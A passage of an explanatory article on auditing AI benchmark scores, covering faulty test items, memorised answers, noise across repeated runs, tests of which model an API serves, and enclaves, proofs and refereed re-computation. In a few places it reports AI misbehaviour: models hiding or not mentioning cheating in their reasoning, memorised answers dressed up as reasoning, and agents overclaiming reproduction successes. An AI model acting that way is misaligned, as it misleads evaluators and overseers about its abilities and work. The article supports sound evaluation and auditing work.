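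This time the faults included tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 of its successes must therefore have been on tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Those successes might reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or knowledge of the original fix, and which of these applies can't be determined from the score.

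### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of them, not only those that models failed. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts weighed the evidence. If they thought a faulty item could be repaired, two expert teams independently proposed corrections.

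They accepted 668 items unchanged and revised 1,143. They marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or the question depended on unstated assumptions. Some of the revised items had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect scoring, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

One wrong answer in the answer key was for a question about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model fills both roles. The probability of accepting a word is min(1, P_target/P_draft), and identical models give equal probabilities, so the rate is exactly 1. The key had "less than 1" because its author had included small numerical differences between hardware routines.

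The team then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only the questions without images. The last two columns cover the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
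| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the corrections to HLE, every model scored between 7.8 and 11.5 points higher overall. The ranking stayed the same, apart from one broken tie, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 had trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points and now trailed it by 4.9. For these models, the errors in HLE had distorted claims about absolute ability much more than claims about which model was best.

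Some of the gain may come from errors in the new answer key. The team used models' answers to help decide which items to trust, and models also suggested repairs. If several models shared a mistake and the experts accepted it, the new key would be wrong and still raise scores. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors. Experts outside the company could check the new key by regrading a random sample of the changed answers.

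### Memorised answers

Faulty test items can raise scores as well as lower them. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the hidden tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct fix fails if it gives the function another name, but a model that has memorized the published fix will use the expected name and pass.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which release introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem texts for some problems. Those problems were evidently in their training data, but the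 test does not show how many points this added to their scores.

In the parameter case, the transcript showed that the model was relying on memory, but transcripts often won't show this. A model that has memorised a fix can write it down with reasoning that looks like ordinary problem-solving, leaving no search or copied file for a scanner to flag. CAISI separates this kind of contamination from answers that an agent finds during a run, which can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Cutting off internet access prevents an agent from looking up answers online but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

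A model's own account is weak evidence of what it did during a run. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI did not have access to the full reasoning of two of the models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

An auditor who suspects memorisation therefore needs evidence from outside the transcript. They can ask the model for details that the item does not contain, as OpenAI did, or test it on items written after its training ended. A model that can't supply the details may still have trained on the item, since it can learn enough to pass a test without being able to recite the solution.

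## Re-running and re-scoring evaluations

Transcripts and test items show how a model got its score, but not whether it would get the same score again. An auditor can check this in three ways, which differ in how much of the original work they reuse.

Re-scoring repeats only the grading, using the model's saved outputs. For Model X, the auditor would run the 500 stored answers through the original grader or a corrected one and recompute the score. Any change in the score must then come from the grading. A repeat run uses the same code, items and settings but collects 500 new answers. In an independent rebuild, a second team uses the written description to write its own harness and prompts for the same benchmark. If the rebuild also gives about 72%, the score probably doesn't depend on a quirk in the first team's code.

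### How scoring rules reorder systems

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, used re-scoring to measure how much the scoring rules alone can change a ranking. Most of their evidence comes from document-level relation extraction, in which a program reads a document and lists facts such as who was born where. They froze several systems' predictions on 498 documents and scored them with different formulas, answer keys and confidence thresholds.

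One re-scoring study measured how much better each system was at finding facts within one sentence than facts spread across several. Researchers often cite a small gap as a sign that a system can combine information. Under the original answer key, one system's gap was 0.031 larger than another's on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.046). Under a revised key, which added true facts missing from the original, the difference was −0.005 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.009), so the two gaps were no longer clearly different. Under the original key, systems had lost points for finding true facts that were missing from it, and some had lost more than others.

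The order of two systems flipped in 13 of 57 such checks. Ten of the flips came from the choice between accepting every prediction with a confidence above 0.5 and using each system's own threshold. The other three came from the answer key, and none came from the scoring formula. Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on flips. If a rule change moves one system's score by one point and another's by two, it can't reverse a lead of more than three points.

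The audit was only partly registered. Some of the data already existed when the team froze its plan on October 3, 2026, and the team logged 147 amendments after that. The count of flips belongs to the exploratory part of the study. The 13 flips are not independent, because the 57 checks share systems. The flip rate probably doesn't carry over to LLM leaderboards, since the audited systems were retrained stand-ins for published ones and few LLM leaderboards use confidence thresholds. When experts corrected Humanity's Last Exam, for example, every model's score rose but the ranking barely changed.

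An auditor can re-score saved outputs from an LLM benchmark with a corrected answer key, a different way of extracting the final answer, or a different rule for timeouts, but needs new outputs to test a new prompt.

### Why repeated runs disagree

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. At temperatures above zero, the model picks each token partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built from three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per set-up. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run of each agent may just be luck.

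Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between runs. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at temperature 0.6, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature can also lower the average score. In a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes partly from rounding, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In this format, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order in which a chip adds them. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves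 it at 1. The order depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the two answers continued differently.

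Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across these runs, one small reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the 30 maths problems of AIME'24 and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit calculations, the two figures fell to zero and 0.12. An auditor can choose 32-bit calculations for an open model, but not for one behind a commercial API.

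Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats can change a model's output even on identical hardware. Their best fix that needed little extra compute was to redo the model's final calculation in 32 bits whenever the top candidate tokens had close scores. This made outputs agree more often in small batches but did not help at batch sizes of eight or more.

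An agent's score can also depend on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the tasks under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the strictest allowance prevented many crashes but had no significant effect on the score, because most of the attempts it saved from crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose because agents could install large software packages and use methods that need a lot of memory. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

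Differences in software and hosting can be even larger. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, compared four common implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. All four used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors and others cut answers short. Requests to Amazon Bedrock through the service OpenRouter lost the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. A re-run through such a host could fail to match the published score even if the publisher had reported everything correctly.

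An LLM judge can add variation. The judge in LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of agents that use tools, writes new grading points for every run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same configuration, in which the best run solved 18 more tasks than the worst. The totals don't show how much of this difference came from the agent and how much from the judge. Grading one set of saved outputs several times would isolate the judge's share.

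| What varied | Test | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and other run-to-run noise | SWE-bench Verified, ten runs per set-up | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst run | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Chips and batch size, at temperature zero | AIME'24, 12 set-ups | Standard deviation of up to 9.15 points | Yuan and colleagues |
| Memory and processor limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points between the strictest limits and none | Anthropic |
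| Memory, up to five times the baseline | SWE-bench, 227 problems | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| API format | tau-bench, MiniMax's model | 23 points, according to MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Agent and judge together | LiveMCPBench, 23 runs | 57.9% to 76.8% | *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* |

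The table omits silent model updates because they have no typical size. A provider might change nothing between two runs, or it might replace the model entirely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that tracked changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time. An auditor who regularly sends the same prompts to an API may notice such a change, but has to rule out the causes in the table before attributing it to an update.

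### The arithmetic of repeated runs

In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose spreading evaluations across many independent validators. To show why, they ran several models ten times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The standard deviation over the ten runs averaged 1.67 points across models, which they compare with a figure of 0.91 for the top ten models on the official leaderboard.

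The 0.91 is the standard deviation of the ten leaderboard scores, although they call it a performance gap in their abstract. A standard deviation that large requires a gap of at least 1.7 points between first and tenth place. The comparison still suggests that luck could reorder many neighbouring models.

Suppose two runs of the same model each have a standard deviation of 1.67 points. Both scores vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 1.67, or 2.36 points. If the scores are normally distributed, 95% of such differences will be smaller than 1.96 × 2.36, or about 4.6 points. In the published data, the ten runs of Qwen-2.5-7B ranged from 80.49% to 85.98%, a difference of nine problems.

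Averaging helps, but slowly. The mean of ten runs has a standard error of 1.67/√10, or about 0.53 points. Suppose model A is truly 0.91 points better than model B. With one run each, B would come out ahead about 35% of the time, and with ten runs each, about 11%. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to distinguish two models:

n ≥ 2 × 1.96² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run and Δ is the true difference. With σ = 1.67 and Δ = 0.91, each model needs 26 runs. Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 53 runs per model.

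If a published score comes from a single run, an auditor who averages ten repeat runs removes most of the noise from their own figure but none from the publisher's. The standard deviation of the difference is √(1.67² + 0.53²), or 1.75 points, so the two figures could still differ by 3.4 points by chance. The publisher can reduce this uncertainty by releasing several original runs.

The 1.67 figure is only a rough guide to other tests. Yang and colleagues varied the inference settings slightly between runs, so an exact repeat might vary less. The noise also differed by model, ranging from 1.38 to 2.63 points for the five smaller models in their detailed results.

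### Error from having only 164 problems

Ten runs give a precise estimate of how well Qwen-2.5-7B solves these 164 problems, but a much less precise estimate of how well it would solve other problems of the same kind. More runs reduce what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not what it calls data noise, which comes from the choice of problems.

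Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 83.6%. If the 164 problems are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of one run is √(0.836 × 0.164 / 164), or 2.9 points, which includes noise from both the choice of problems and the variation between runs. The model's run-to-run standard deviation was 1.92 points, so even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of about √(2.9² − 1.92²), or 2.2 points, and reducing it further would require more problems.

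Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of noise in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times each, with two prompts, on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems added little information. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. When the 16 models were ranked, the data were not enough to tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. These figures come from one benchmark at temperature 0.3, and repetition would help more if the models' answers varied more.

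Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the same 99. An auditor checking whether a re-run matches a published score should use an interval that includes only prediction noise, because both runs use the same problems. An interval for the claim that one model is better at programming in general must also include variation from the choice of problems.

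Two models can share much of the data noise, since a hard problem tends to be hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* therefore recommends comparing them problem by problem. Suppose models A and B disagree on 20 of the 164 problems, with A alone solving 13 and B alone solving seven. A leads by 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to about 4.1 points. The lead is not significant either way, but the paired test could detect a smaller difference.

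### Independent rebuilds

Despite these sources of variation, Epoch AI found no significant differences between developers' published scores and its own results for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a simple benchmark. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

The comparison was too imprecise to rule out small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about four to six points off before the test would flag it. These standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, which is too small to suggest serious inflation.

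Reproducing a research result can take a lot of work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Before any agent started, the researchers chose the result it had to reproduce, how close it had to get and its computing budget. They picked the result from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. For one paper on adapting image models, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

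Each agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to install the software, run the experiment and report whether the result held up. Four agents attempted each paper once. The table shows the best agent's success rate for each kind of release. "Weights" are the trained model's internal numbers.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
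| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 5 audited each agent's report, treating it as unverified. It traced every reported number to the command that produced it, compared the experiment with the target and, where the records left doubt, recalculated the result from saved outputs. It never reran the experiment. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, reduced the agent's score to zero.

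Across the 400 combinations of agent and paper, the agents claimed 128 successes, but the LLM auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too cautious, claiming 19 successes when the auditor confirmed 27. The most common error, which occurred in 63 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Computing time was rarely the obstacle, as failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

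Three people also graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the LLM auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on which runs had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines two shares: of the runs the auditor judged successful, how many the human graders did too, and of the runs the graders judged successful, how many the auditor did too. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Only one person graded each run, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

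A failed attempt in RECLAIM is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent, random variation or the paper, because no person had reproduced the results on the same computers. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, so the success rates don't show what the strongest agents can do. A confirmed success is more informative, although an agent may have seen a paper's released code during training.

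### Testing which model an API serves

Re-running a test through an API checks the named model only if the provider is serving that model. Asking the model for its name is an unreliable way to confirm this. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually give their family but not their size or precision, and that a hidden instruction often made them give a false identity.

Model equality testing is a statistical test that compares the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the models are identical, an API answer should resemble the copy's answers as closely as those resemble one another. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as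 much as the real ones, the API is probably serving something else. When Cai and colleagues replaced small models with quantised versions, the test's detection rate was usually below 20%.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a second method, which ranks each API answer among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Any observable deviation counts as a mismatch, including one caused by quantisation or an added prompt.

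That is a problem because honest providers often change the temperature, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. A trusted copy of the model first measures how surprising it finds each returned answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it, and the formula adds these up over the whole answer. The test then finds the single temperature at which the batch's z scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. If a substitute model produced the answers, some remain surprising even after this adjustment. The test counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than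 an honest configuration would normally produce.

On 26 ordinary endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues also simulated providers that sent 10% of 200 requests to a different model, and the test detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was one deployment of the previous Qwen release, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests.

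An alarm doesn't prove fraud, because the test flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits for adding its own system prompt, which the provider had disclosed. The test also passed endpoints that served heavily quantised models when the answers were short. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The benchmark score would then be genuine, but customers would get a different model.

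A test run today also can't establish which model produced last month's score. API-TAIL needs only prompts and answers, so an auditor could in principle apply it to the saved outputs of the original run, but Mei and colleagues did not test it that way.

Partial substitution may matter less for a benchmark score than for a customer's bill. If 10% of requests go to a model that scores ten points lower, the expected score falls by only one point, which run-to-run variation could easily hide.

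### When a re-run repeats the flaw

Suppose an auditor repeats the test on Model X and gets 71.4%, which differs from the published score by well under the expected noise. The match is evidence that the publisher calculated the score correctly, and it suggests that the stated settings are enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence that the publisher tested Model X, since both runs may have used the same mislabelled endpoint. It is no evidence that the answer key or the judge is accurate, because the re-run used the same ones.

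Repeating a flawed test only makes the wrong score look more certain. An auditor has to change the part of the test that might be causing the flaw to expose it. Cursor did this for a second coding benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, by re-running it with the same restrictions it used for SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, but Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 7.5. Re-running the benchmark in the standard harness, without those restrictions, would have left the leaks open and given the higher scores again.

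## Proving how a score was computed

An auditor can't be sure which model answered when re-running a test through an API, or whether someone has edited a stored log. Several techniques give stronger evidence that a score came from a particular model and test. A publisher can run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip signs a statement of what ran. The publisher can also attach a mathematical proof to each output showing how it was computed. Alternatively, independent parties can run the same test and settle any disagreement by repeating one small part of the calculation.

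The publisher usually has to plan for this before the run. A chip can't sign the result of a test that ran outside its enclave, so the publisher of an existing score, such as Model X's 72%, would have to rerun the test inside an enclave.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an enclave as a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that other software on the server can't read it. The processor also hashes the enclave's code and data as they load. In a procedure called remote attestation, it signs these hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then compare the signed hashes with those of software they have inspected.

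Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this for benchmarks. It is meant for a developer who won't hand over a model's weights and an auditor who won't hand over the questions. The audit has five steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the image's hashes and the public key.
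2. The developer and the auditor each check the statement against the published image. If it matches, only that software holds the private key.
3. The developer encrypts the model with the enclave's key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both uploads, then runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the uploaded code from tampering with the rest of the enclave.
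5. The test code outputs one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

Anyone can now check that a model with a given hash got a given score on a given test, without seeing the weights or the questions. If the test code includes the settings, the code's hash fixes them too, but outsiders can read them only if the auditor releases the code.

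The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, so a verifier needs an up-to-date list of which software versions are safe. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. But this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the model and questions.

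### The double-blind pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run computations on each other's data without seeing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined rehearsed an enclave evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The rehearsal used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret questions.

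A researcher first wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The enclave received the real files only after both had signed. It then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, so nearly all the time went on agreeing what to run.

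In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first of its kind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from a generation that Google had already replaced.

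DeepMind held the model's weights, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. AVERI, which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. PySyft managed how each side's code and files were submitted, approved and run in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the weights, and DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

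Neither announcement gives a score, the number of prompts or the grading method. Both refer readers to a joint technical report for the details. The announcements are evidence that a large developer's legal and security teams can agree to such a test, but they contain nothing about how safe or capable the model was.

Google owned the model, the cloud and the enclave product, Confidential Space, so the evaluators relied on a Google product to hide their prompts from Google. Google Cloud has described versions of Confidential Space that run on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. On those chips, the signatures would depend on the manufacturers' keys, so the evaluators would not be relying on Google alone. Google would still have physical access to the machines. It seems unlikely to attack them over a small model's score, but the risk would matter more if the prompts were classified.

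The name "double-blind" is also open to objection, because AVERI and the Singapore institute knew whose model they were testing. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the treatment. An evaluator who knows whose model is being tested might choose harder questions or a stricter grader.

OpenMined uses the term differently, to mean that each organisation keeps its own material hidden from the other. Knowing the developer's name can't influence the grading if both sides approve an automatic grader before the run. But it can still influence which prompts and grader the evaluator submits for approval, so "mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name.

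The same approach can protect other kinds of test data. Earlier in August, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of the MedPerf platform that tests medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to benchmarks.

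The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on public test questions and produces proofs that the committed weights generated the outputs. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score from the outputs. Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't require trusting a chip maker. However, the test questions are public, while an enclave can hide both the questions and the weights.

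Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the run. A simple test for matrix multiplication, the most common operation in an LLM, gives an idea of how. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 3), and works out both sides:

B × r = (23, 31), and A × (23, 31) = (85, 193)

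C × r = (85, 193)

The results match. If the developer had changed the 22 in C to 23, C × r would have been (88, 193) and the check would have failed. A wrong C can pass for some choices of r, but the chance is negligible when r is drawn at random from a large enough range of numbers. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes 48 million.

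Proof systems for LLMs use more elaborate versions of this idea. *Sable* (2026) uses one called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a few values at random points. The developer supplies those values with evidence that they match the commitment. A zero-knowledge system also masks them so they reveal nothing about the weights. *Sable* leaves this masking to future work, so it doesn't guarantee the weights stay secret.

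Other parts of an LLM are harder to prove than matrix multiplication. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, took 56% to 64% of the proving time for the four models that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) broke down by operation. The older system zkLLM saves work by approximating such functions, which could change an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. The proof would then cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. *Sable* avoids this by specifying every rounding step exactly. A developer whose software already followed the same rounding rules could in principle prove an old result if it had kept the weights and prompts.

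Memory is another constraint. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the model into parts and proves each one separately. Each proof was about 3.6 kilobytes, regardless of the model's width. EZKL, an earlier tool that proves the whole model at once, produced a proof of over 14 megabytes and then ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. But *NanoZK* timed complete blocks of a model only at sizes well below GPT-2's, and its figure of about two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 GPUs is a projection.

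### Refereed re-computation

A customer who can't run a large model could pay several providers to run it and accept the majority's answer. This works only if most of the providers are honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol from the company Gensyn that needs only one honest provider. If the providers disagree, a referee with little computing power, such as the customer, finds out who is wrong.

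Suppose two providers run Model X on the same item and return different 800-token answers. Each sends the referee a hash of its intermediate results after every 40 tokens. The hashes match up to token 360 and differ at token 400. The providers then rerun tokens 361 to 400, sending a hash after each token, and the referee sees that the hashes first differ at token 373.

Producing that token took a long series of operations in a fixed order. The providers now send a hash for each operation, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. Each provider then reveals which operation it performed at that point, along with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. How the referee settles the dispute depends on what differs:

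- If the providers performed different operations, the referee checks which one the model's specification calls for.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to an earlier result or a stored weight that both providers had agreed on.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs and repeats that one operation.

Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers also redo some work. If they save N checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat at most 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1) of the run, which is about 5% with 20 checkpoints.

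The protocol fails if honest providers can get different results, which often happens because different chips add numbers in different orders. Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that always adds them in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, a GPU can calculate the cells of the result in any order, but it must add up the products within each cell one after another. The version that Arun and colleagues tested supported only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on a single GPU.

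The method still depends on at least one provider being honest, because if all of them are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong output. Providers that rent from the same data centre could also share a fault and give the same wrong answer, so no dispute would start. A lazy provider might copy another's answer, though a protocol can prevent this by making all providers commit to a hash of their output before anyone reveals theirs. Since every provider needs the weights, the method suits open models much better than closed ones.

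Gensyn has also applied Verde to LLM judges. In *Introducing Judge*, Gensyn argues that nobody can reliably reproduce the verdicts of judges behind closed APIs, because those judges can change without notice. Its own judge, Judge, runs on software that gives identical results on different devices, and Verde resolves any disagreement about its output. In the first application, models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while evidence appears step by step. Early correct bets pay more, and Judge decides which answer wins.

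Verde can confirm that the judge model reached a particular verdict from particular evidence, but not that the verdict is right. If the judge tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, every honest provider will reproduce that preference exactly.

### Costs and model sizes

The table gives the measured overhead of each method. Most of the proof figures come from a comparison in *Sable* that also covers FlashProve, another recent zero-knowledge system. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (its "active" parameters) for each token.

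| Method | System and model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave | Schnabl and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit form | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, at 1.84 tokens per second |
| Zero-knowledge proof | zkLLM, LLaMA 2 13B | 30.2 milliseconds per token for each billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | FlashProve, a mixture of experts | 0.56 milliseconds per token for each billion active parameters |
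| Proof that doesn't hide the weights | *Sable*, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.48 to 0.75 milliseconds per token for each billion parameters |
| Refereed re-computation | RepOps, Llama 3.1 8B | 98% more time per provider, with at least two providers |

In *Attestable Audits*, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, which cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but according to the detailed results, that is the ratio between an ordinary CPU and a GPU. The enclave more than doubled the CPU's cost.

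GPU enclaves should be much cheaper, but estimates vary. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production system to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference, while Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 5% for the GPU enclave itself. Neither team measured this on a large model. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that enclaves are typically still impractical for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

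Proofs have become much more efficient to produce. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a calculation took at least 10,000 times as much computation as doing it. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, although it used a faster GPU and does not hide the weights.

Suppose Model X has 32 billion parameters and each of the 500 items involves 1,000 tokens, including the prompt and answer. At *Sable*'s rate, proving the whole test would take 2 to 3.5 hours on one GPU. At zkLLM's rate, it would take more than five days. For a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens per item, both would take at least 20 times as long.

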